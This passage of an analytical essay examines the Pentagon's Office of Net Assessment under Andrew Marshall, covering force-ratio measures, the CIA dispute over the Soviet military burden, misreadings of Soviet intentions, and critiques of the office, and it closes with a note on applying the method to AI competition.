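The most likely reason is rounding. Working backward from 1.85 gives a ratio of about 1.55 for 1965, which someone may have shortened to 1.5. Gorman attributes the two growth rates and the final ratio to Karber's study of February 1978, a month before ONA's assessment. The study and the assessment probably contain the same calculation, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures.

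The choice of starting year also matters. On ONA's chart, the ratio had already reached 1.7 by 1970 and took another seven years to reach 1.85. An analyst who started in 1970 would have reported a much gentler trend. One likely cause of the early rise is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The weapons balance tilts toward the East*, the Pact added 150,000 troops on the central front between 1965 and 1980, half of them Soviet forces that stayed after the invasion. Analysts can often detect a poorly chosen trend by moving the first year by a few years and checking whether the conclusion changes.

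### What the score leaves out

A WUV measures a unit's weapons but not its training or logistics. CBO points out that NATO therefore got no credit for spending more of its resources on logistics than the Pact did. The ground-force totals also omit aircraft, although by the late 1970s both sides thought NATO had a substantial edge in tactical air power.

Divisions also differ in readiness. CBO judged only 52 of the Pact's 121 divisions fully ready for combat in peacetime. The least ready had about a fifth of their soldiers, though they might have a full set of older equipment. An analyst who doesn't mark such a division down will greatly overstate its strength.

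A total for a whole theater also cannot allow for surprise. Karber and his colleagues applied the method to France in 1940 and found the two sides fairly even overall. But the Germans had accepted worse odds elsewhere to mass 45 divisions against 15 in the Ardennes, an advantage of 3 to 1 in divisions and 4 to 1 in WUV. An analyst with only the theater total would have had no warning of the breakthrough.

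A force ratio alone is a poor forecast of who will win a battle. Watts reports a study by Robert McQuie, an operations researcher, of 571 battles since 1600. Defenders who outnumbered attackers by between 1.33 and 4 to 1 won only 45 percent of the time. Watts concludes that force ratios very rarely drive the outcome. That goes a bit far, because a commander who attacks a larger force usually has some other reason to expect success.

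Marshall came to much the same view, writing in 1986 that such measures had helped in understanding long-term trends but had clearly failed to predict the outcomes of military operations. By 1992 the director of the Army agency that invented the WUV was complaining that nobody knew what the current scores meant.

The ratio's bearing on deterrence is also unclear. CBO thought WUVs were better for judging deterrence than for judging the ability to fight a war, whereas Watts finds it far from obvious what the trend meant for deterrence. The 1977 CIA memorandum gives CBO some support. The agency had obtained a secret Soviet document that scored the divisions of both alliances. The Soviet scoring gave the Pact an advantage of 1.86 to 1 in Central Europe and the American method gave 1.92 to 1, while a plain count of divisions gave 2.24 to 1. If Soviet planners were calculating the balance in much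 the same way, the ratio may have affected how they saw their chances. The similar results don't show that the scores were right, since both sides could have been leaving out the same things.

### Asymmetries and the criterion problem

The second part covers lasting differences between the two sides as well as trends. The criterion problem is hard to avoid in comparing these differences, because which side is ahead can depend on the measure.

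In 1956 the United States had 35 operational strategic nuclear launchers (heavy bombers and long-range missiles) for every Soviet one. By 1970 the Soviets had slightly more launchers (1.1 to 1), but the United States had 2.7 times as many warheads on its launchers, since one launcher can carry several. An analyst could therefore call the 1970 forces roughly equal by counting launchers, or give the United States a large lead by counting warheads.

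Ten years later, in 1980, which side was ahead still depended on the measure. The United States had more than 11,000 strategic warheads deployed and the Soviets had about 9,000. Including tactical weapons put the Soviets ahead, with a stockpile of more than 30,000 warheads to the Americans' roughly 24,000.

The right measure depends on the question. Warheads are the better guide to how many targets a side could hit. Launchers are better for estimating how much an attacker would have to destroy in a first strike, and Watts prefers total stockpiles for gauging the resources each side was using up. Marshall recognized that even a crude count can matter if allies and adversaries believe in it, and he wanted the basic assessment to cover perceptions as well as forces. A ratio given without the question it is meant to address, or a measure that changes halfway through the argument, is a warning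 sign. Choosing measures was still a problem for Pentagon planners in 1990, when Andre recommended that they pay special attention to how they selected and used them.

Costs raise the same difficulty. In 1970 Marshall compared the American F-4 fighter, at about $4 million, with the Soviet MiG-21, at about $1 million. He wondered whether the United States was pricing itself out of the competition. For $400 million, one side could have 100 F-4s and the other 400 MiG-21s. How much better would the F-4 have to be? If each aircraft simply adds its own effectiveness to the total, the answer is four times. But in the model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. The F-4 would then have to be 16 times as effective, because

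16 × 100² = 1 × 400².

Neither answer settles the matter. Between December 1971 and January 1973, American and North Vietnamese aircraft fought 112 engagements in which at least one aircraft was lost. In 91 of them, the losing crew did not know it was under attack or found out too late. An analyst can learn little about crews' awareness from the price and number of aircraft. The cost comparison was still worth making because it identified a possible problem that a count of aircraft would have hidden, but it could not show by itself that the United States was getting poor value.

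### Key uncertainties

In 1970, Marshall tried to compare the American and Soviet forces as a whole for a panel that Kissinger had set up, but he ended up mostly listing obstacles. Little information was available on Soviet logistics, training and readiness, and the Pentagon had no credible way to judge how American forces would do against Soviet ones in a particular contingency.

Of the many unknowns of this kind, the useful ones are those that could change the basic assessment. In Central Europe, one was how quickly each side could bring up its reserves. CBO found that estimates of the time the Pact needed to prepare its less ready divisions and move them to the front ranged from just over two weeks to four months. Official estimates put the delay for American reserve divisions at 11 weeks. So the Pact's last divisions might arrive two months before the American ones or several weeks after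 them. If an assessment mentions a range like this but then uses a single date without explanation, the uncertainty has not affected the analysis.

Information about one's own side can be just as unreliable. Gorman took command of an American mechanized division in Germany in July 1977. A month later a CIA analyst published a comparison of forces in which he listed 270 medium tanks and 270 major antitank weapons for such a division. Gorman's division had 392 of the tanks and 574 of the antitank weapons. The analyst put the Pact's advantage in armored division equivalents at 1.7 to 1, and better American data might have lowered it further.

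The error arose because the military services and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) resisted any intelligence work that judged American forces. When Gorman asked a DIA office to update a chart comparing the armor on Soviet tanks with the penetrating power of American antitank weapons, it replied that it had no access to the American data and that the job was outside its charter. An assessor therefore needs to check American figures with the units themselves where possible.

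Soviet objectives were another major uncertainty, and American observers often misread them.

### Emerging problems and opportunities

The last part was meant to alert the secretary to a problem, or to a chance to compete better, early enough to act. Marshall wanted only two or three items, so the analyst had to choose those that mattered most for the future of the balance. A list of ten usually meant that the analyst had not done so. The format excluded recommendations such as "buy more tanks", but an analyst could write that the Pact was gaining in ground weapons and that American electronics might offer a way to offset this.

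Watts writes that the worsening ratio in Europe prompted William Perry, who was in charge of Pentagon research, to start what Perry called the "offset strategy" in 1977. It was meant to make up for the larger Soviet conventional forces with stealth aircraft, precision munitions, wide-area surveillance, satellite navigation and computer networks.

Perry started in 1977, before Karber's study and ONA's assessment, which both date from early 1978, so neither can have prompted him to start. He may have known of the trend from Karber's earlier net assessment of Soviet ground forces, produced in October 1976. Even earlier, in February 1975, a Pentagon planning program had reported that non-nuclear weapons able to land almost exactly on target looked feasible and militarily effective. ONA's assessment probably gave officials a clearer account of a problem they already had in mind.

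The opportunity was real, at least on paper. In 1988 CBO compared several ways of strengthening NATO over twenty years. Adding an American division would cost about $41 billion and, 60 days after the Pact mobilized, reduce its advantage by 2 percent. Modern weapons for close combat would cost about $48 billion and have the same effect. Weapons that could find and destroy Pact reinforcements far behind the front, much as Perry had envisaged, would cost about $50 billion and reduce the advantage by 11 percent. But many of these weapons were still in development, and CBO warned that they might not work as planned.

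### The working tools

Bracken sums up the net assessor's approach to tools as "model simple and think complex". In his view, large computer models tend to hide how uncertain the relationships between their variables are. The four tools he lists as most common are simpler, and each works best for a different purpose.

Trend data help most at the start, when the analyst wants to know what has changed and how fast. Bracken recommends asking where current trends will lead if nobody acts. The answer is a starting point, since the rival may well act.

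Scenarios are better for finding out when a total would mislead. Gorman describes a 1979 Pentagon study of a hypothetical Pact attack in 1984, which used WUVs to compare two ways of distributing the same forces. If the Pact sought superiority along the whole front, it would have 6.1 to 1 against one German and one British corps, and at least 1.5 to 1 everywhere else. If it accepted equal numbers elsewhere, it could have 8.3 to 1 against those two corps. Gorman thought WUVs worked best for comparisons at this level or below. According to the study, even these figures did not predict who would win.

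War games are useful when the result depends on how an opponent adapts. In a 1983 simulator trial of a new American air-to-air missile that most people expected to dominate, the pilots playing the enemy worked out its range from unclassified sources, used their warning receivers to tell when American radars were tracking them, and turned away in time. After more than 10,000 simulated sorties, the analysts concluded that the most important factor was which pilots better understood what was happening in the fight. A calculation from the missile's specifications would have missed this unless somebody had thought of the countermove beforehand. The pilots playing the enemy were Americans, though, and a Soviet pilot with different training and orders might not have made the same discovery.

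The analyst needs considered judgment throughout, because the other three tools can't determine which measure to use or which two problems to present to the secretary. Judgment is also the hardest of the four for an outsider to check. The best protection is for the analyst to write down why they chose one measure over another and what evidence would change the conclusion.

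## Judging an assessment against the evidence

Outsiders can check very few of ONA's conclusions. The best documented exception is Marshall's long argument with the CIA about the Soviet military burden (military spending as a share of gross national product).

### The Soviet military burden

Schlesinger ran the CIA for part of 1973, and its economists insisted that the Soviet military took about 6 or 7 percent of GNP, much like the American one. According to Watts, who was no neutral party after two tours in ONA, Schlesinger and Marshall thought this couldn't be right. The Soviet economy was supposedly about half the size of the American one, yet the Soviets were spending at least as much on their forces. If American GNP is 100 and American military spending is 6, the Soviet burden must be at least

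6 ÷ 50 = 12 percent.

When Marshall moved to the Pentagon that October, one of the first jobs Schlesinger gave him was to make the CIA look again.

This argument was known as the GNP paradox, and the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) rebuts it in detail. Soviet leaders paid for their forces in rubles, and in rubles those forces were cheap, because conscripts earned little and arms factories were more efficient than factories making consumer goods. For 1973 the agency put defense at 23 billion rubles out of a GNP of 353 billion, or 6.5 percent. At American prices it came to $90 billion out of $914 billion, or nearly 10 percent. Most people who used dollars got 13 percent, because they also mistakenly divided the $90 billion by a lower GNP figure, $697 billion, which came from averaging comparisons in the two currencies. About half of the gap between 6.5 and 13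 percent therefore came from the choice of currency, and half from mixing two kinds of GNP.

The reasoning was sound, but the ruble prices were wrong. In 1975 the CIA thought it might be underestimating Soviet defense spending by 20 percent at most. In May 1976, according to the CIA veteran Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, it raised its figure for 1975 from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion, an increase of 60 to 75 percent. It now put the defense burden since 1970 at 11 to 13 percent. The CIA had found few new weapons. About nine-tenths of the change came from better information on prices and costs, which showed that the weapons it already knew about cost far more rubles than it had thought.

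Schlesinger and Marshall had reached roughly the CIA's new figure with an argument that skipped a step. Their conclusion held because Soviet arms were not nearly as cheap in rubles as the CIA had believed. By 1983 the CIA put the Soviet burden at about 14 percent, twice the American share, as the paradox had implied. The revision also weakened Marshall's worry that the Soviets were getting more for their money, since the same forces turned out to be a much heavier burden.

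The estimates then drifted further apart. The two from 1989 appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|---:|
| 1973 | CIA | 6–7% |
| 1976 | CIA | 11–13% |
| 1986 | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 15–17% |
| 1987 | Marshall | 20–30% |
| 1989 | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader | 9% |
| 1989 | Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American pressure group | 23–25% |
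| 2001 | Marshall | 35–50% |

Marshall's numerator was larger because he counted more. CIA economists mostly included what American intelligence could see, such as troops, weapons, military research and the space program. By 1987 Marshall had added civil defense, preparations for industrial mobilization, and the cost of building military features into airliners, ferries and fishing boats. He also added the cost of the Soviet Union's empire abroad. In 2001 Vitaly Shlykov, a former officer of the Soviet General Staff, told him about "gigantic war reserve stocks" that American intelligence had missed. The Soviets had built these stocks because they greatly overestimated what American factories could produce in a war.

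Soviet GNP, the denominator in the military burden, was also in dispute. In 1979 Igor Birman, an émigré economist, warned Marshall that the CIA might be overstating the Soviet economy by as much as a factor of two. A baseline with the CIA's GNP estimate at 100 and military spending at 16, the middle of the 1986 range, makes it possible to compare the effect of each correction.

| Assumption | Spending | GNP | Burden |
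|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| Wider definition (middle of Marshall's 1987 range) | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Economy half as large | 16 | 50 | 32% |
| Both corrections | 25 | 50 | 50% |

Halving the estimate of Soviet GNP raises the estimated military burden more than adding all the extra spending Marshall lists, and by itself brings the CIA's figure close to the bottom of his 2001 range. Noren accepts that the CIA overstated Soviet GNP, but thinks realistic corrections would lower it from 50 percent of the American level to no less than 40 percent. At 40 percent, the burden would rise from 16 to 20 percent. Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, put Soviet GNP at no more than 30 percent of the American level and the burden at about 25 percent.

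Birman's correction raises the military's share of Soviet GNP measured in rubles only if the ruble estimate of GNP was also too high, though Watts treats it as a straightforward correction to the denominator. The problem goes back to the 1975 dispute about currencies. If the CIA overvalued shoddy Soviet refrigerators when it converted rubles into dollars, the Soviet economy was smaller relative to the American one than the agency thought, but the share of rubles going to the military was unchanged.

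The wider definition is also open to question. Noren reports that when the CIA tried including civil defense and the cost of empire in a comparison in the 1980s, Soviet spending rose relative to American spending by only a couple of percentage points. This doesn't refute Marshall, because the wider definition may have raised the American total too, but it makes a very large effect harder to believe.

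Nobody has settled how large the Soviet military burden was. A committee that reviewed the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee in the late 1980s praised the agency's reports on the Soviet economy, but found that its burden estimates relied on little data and questionable methods. The evidence is strong that 6 or 7 percent was far too low. A figure between 15 and 25 percent seems defensible, depending on what one counts. The case for 35 to 50 percent is much weaker, because it depends on the full GNP correction and on stockpiles that Marshall heard about from one Russian colonel.

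Even an exact figure for the Soviet defense burden would not have shown how it would affect the country. In 1975 the CIA calculated that if defense had taken only 6 percent of GNP from 1951 to 1971, growth would have been 6.4 percent a year instead of 6.1. It used the old, low spending figures, so the true effect was probably larger. Watts regards the burden as one contributor to the Soviet collapse and perhaps not the main one. Noren puts more weight on Gorbachev's badly designed reforms and on bad luck, including the fall in energy prices after 1985.

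### Misreading Soviet aims

A rival's aims are harder to check than its spending, for which analysts can at least compare estimates. The best evidence on how badly Americans misread Soviet aims comes from research that ONA itself paid for. Around the end of the Soviet Union, staff of the BDM Corporation interviewed former Soviet officers, military analysts and defense industry officials, and compared their accounts with American assessments. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) concluded that Americans had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons.

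Burr and Savranskaya (2009), the archivists who published the interview study, summarize its evidence in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They report that a Soviet Defense Ministry study found in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Almost all of those interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Some pointed to American missile silos, which looked poorly protected and stood close together. They reasoned that missiles unable to survive an attack must be meant for use before one.

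Americans sometimes underestimated the Soviet threat as well as overestimating it. Soviet leaders had kept open the option of striking first if they saw an American attack coming, but American officials came to play this possibility down. In a crisis, the United States might therefore have taken a step that provoked the attack it was trying to prevent.

Hines and his colleagues also thought Americans had missed the power of the Soviet defense industry. It delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and its officials resisted cuts in missile production because people would lose their jobs. An analyst who inferred Soviet aims from the number of missiles was therefore partly measuring the influence of the factories. Marshall had been telling people since the 1960s to look at Soviet organizations this way. Yet he sent the study out with a note that he was not entirely satisfied with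 it, and Burr and Savranskaya infer that he doubted the claim about industry. The claim was open to some doubt, because the witnesses were recalling events from years earlier and retired officers had an obvious motive to blame the industrialists. One general said the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy" when Dmitri Ustinov, a leader of the defense industry, became defense minister.

These findings are a problem for net assessment, because the basic assessment begins with what each side wants. Suppose Soviet leaders built missiles because they expected an American first strike. A more accurate American missile might deter an aggressor, but it would confirm these leaders' fears and give them a reason to build more. Cost imposition carries the same danger, because it works by worrying the rival.

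American analysts also settled on their view of Soviet aims very early. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes a full consensus by mid-1946 that Soviet leaders believed conflict with the West was historically destined. Marshall did at least list Soviet objectives among the key uncertainties. A safer practice is to write the assessment twice, once assuming the rival is aggressive and once assuming it is frightened, and to tell the reader which conclusions hold in both versions. Conclusions about trends in forces and costs will often hold in both, but advice about what would deter the rival may not.

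### Competitive strategies, 1986 to 1990

In February 1986 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, announced that "competitive strategies" would be a major theme of his department. He meant strategies that use American advantages against an adversary's weaknesses, which Marshall had advocated at RAND, and he wanted this kind of thinking to become routine throughout the department. Graham Allison, Marshall's former colleague at RAND, played a key part in getting the Pentagon to act on the idea.

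According to Andre, one task force then worked on a conventional war centered on NATO Europe, and a second on American non-nuclear strategic capabilities. The department's Competitive Strategies Council and the senior military commanders each assessed whether the first group's proposals were feasible, an intelligence committee reviewed them, and a joint committee tested them in war games. The Joint Staff, the Pentagon's program analysts and Congress's auditors then followed up on the war games.

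Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, kept the initiative going at first, but it had more or less stopped functioning by the time he left in January 1989. George Bush had strongly supported it in his 1988 presidential campaign, but nearly two years into his presidency, the department still had not decided whether to continue it.

Weinberger's departure probably hurt the initiative, which had been his personal project. The Soviet Union was also changing so quickly that plans for a long competition with it needed rethinking. The initiative was meant to guide decades of competition but lasted about three years, roughly the normal tenure of a defense secretary. Acting on a net assessment requires support that will outlast the official who commissioned it.

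Andre nevertheless concluded that the initiative had done much good work and that the Pentagon should develop it further. Besides planning games, he wanted to improve assessments of military balances, analysis that imitates the rival's methods, and studies of particular military contingencies. His employer had held a contract for research on the long-term competition since 1985, and the Pentagon's Competitive Strategies Office had sponsored his review, so his support for more research is unsurprising. His account of the initiative's collapse is more convincing because it went against his interests.

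The episode is better evidence about the Pentagon than about the quality of the diagnosis. So much else was changing in the Soviet Union that nobody could have isolated the effect of three years of competitive strategies on Soviet behavior.

### The case against the office

Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, makes the main criticisms of ONA in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), a hostile review of *The Last Warrior*. The book is a biography of Marshall by Watts and Andrew Krepinevich, who both worked for him.

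Desch first objects to ONA's secrecy. ONA had produced roughly twenty-five net assessments in four decades, and only one, a 1992 report on changes in military technology, had been declassified. The armed services would be even less willing to reveal their weaknesses if the results might appear in a newspaper, but that is a better reason for ten years of secrecy than for forty. The burden dispute is so well documented partly because Marshall published his 1987 estimate in a congressional volume, where other economists could attack it.

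The number of assessments is also rather small, about one every twenty months. The office spent money on other work too, including outside research such as the Hines study, so a count of net assessments understates its output. Anyone judging ONA's record should therefore ask whether a claimed success came from a net assessment, a contractor's study or a private conversation with Marshall.

People close to Marshall have told most of the success stories. His former staff called themselves alumni of "St. Andrew's Prep". Krepinevich and Watts both worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that reportedly got almost $3 million a year, about 40 percent of its budget, from ONA. When Desch went through the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall had served, he found only two mentions of him, one of them perfunctory. This is weaker evidence against his influence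 than it seems, since secretaries can hardly describe secret advice in a memoir. Former staff are often the only people who have read the assessments. It is sensible to trust their account of what an assessment contained more than their account of its influence, and to look for documents written before the outcome was known.

Desch applies this kind of scrutiny to the burden dispute. In 1991 Marshall told a senior CIA official that the agency's estimates of Soviet defense programs had been "the major foundation" for ONA's work on military investment. Desch takes this to mean that Marshall was happy to use CIA figures when they suited him. But Marshall may have been consistent, because an analyst can accept the CIA's estimate of what a Soviet tank cost and still think that the agency left out the fishing boats or got the size of the economy wrong.

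Long horizons make it hard to show that an assessment was mistaken. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019), Marshall considered predictions a dangerous foundation for national security. That view is reasonable, but later events cannot prove an assessor wrong if he predicts nothing. In 1972 Marshall wrote that the competition with the Soviet Union was, "for planning purposes, endless". The competition ended nineteen years later. His admirers can correctly reply that he was stating a planning assumption, but then it is hard to say what would have counted against him. An assessment can still be tested on what it says about the present. For example, the claim that the Soviet burden had to be at least 12 percent could be checked, and the CIA's own revision supported it within three years.

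The most serious charge is that the office inflated threats. Desch writes that Marshall pushed his insights to "their most hawkish extremes". He cites Marshall's part in Team B, a 1976 exercise in which hard-line outsiders used secret intelligence to reach gloomier conclusions than the CIA's. He also thinks Marshall neglected terrorism before September 2001 because he was preoccupied with China and new military technology. And he asks why Marshall felt such urgency about competing with the Soviet Union if he knew its economy was in deep trouble.

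A fair answer to that last question is that a rival in economic trouble can still be heavily armed, and Marshall's strategy was to make the trouble worse. A high burden of military spending was evidence of Soviet weakness as well as of Soviet effort. Marshall also sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed ethnic divisions in the Red Army, and these reportedly made him less pessimistic about the balance of conventional forces.

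Like ONA, the CIA overestimated the Soviets. Noren admits that the agency kept forecasting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year in Soviet defense spending for years after weapons purchases had leveled off in the mid-1970s. When it corrected itself in 1983, its own senior officials and the Pentagon strongly resisted the change. On this record, ONA seems to have been better at spotting what a rival found difficult than at judging what the rival wanted. This bias is dangerous in an office whose clients are already inclined to expect the worst.

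Net assessment depends on long trends to extrapolate and on rival organizations stable enough to have habits, and both are hard to find in the competition in artificial intelligence. Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use only since late 2022, so there is no twenty-year record of how the United States and China compete in them. Marshall could study a Soviet air defense service with decades of history, whereas some of the leading AI developers are much younger. The method fits the slower parts of the competition better, such as chip factories, electricity supply, the training of engineers, and the way armed forces buy and adopt software. For the models themselves, an assessor would probably have to look only a year or two ahead and revise the assessment often, which is not the kind of work Marshall designed the method to do.
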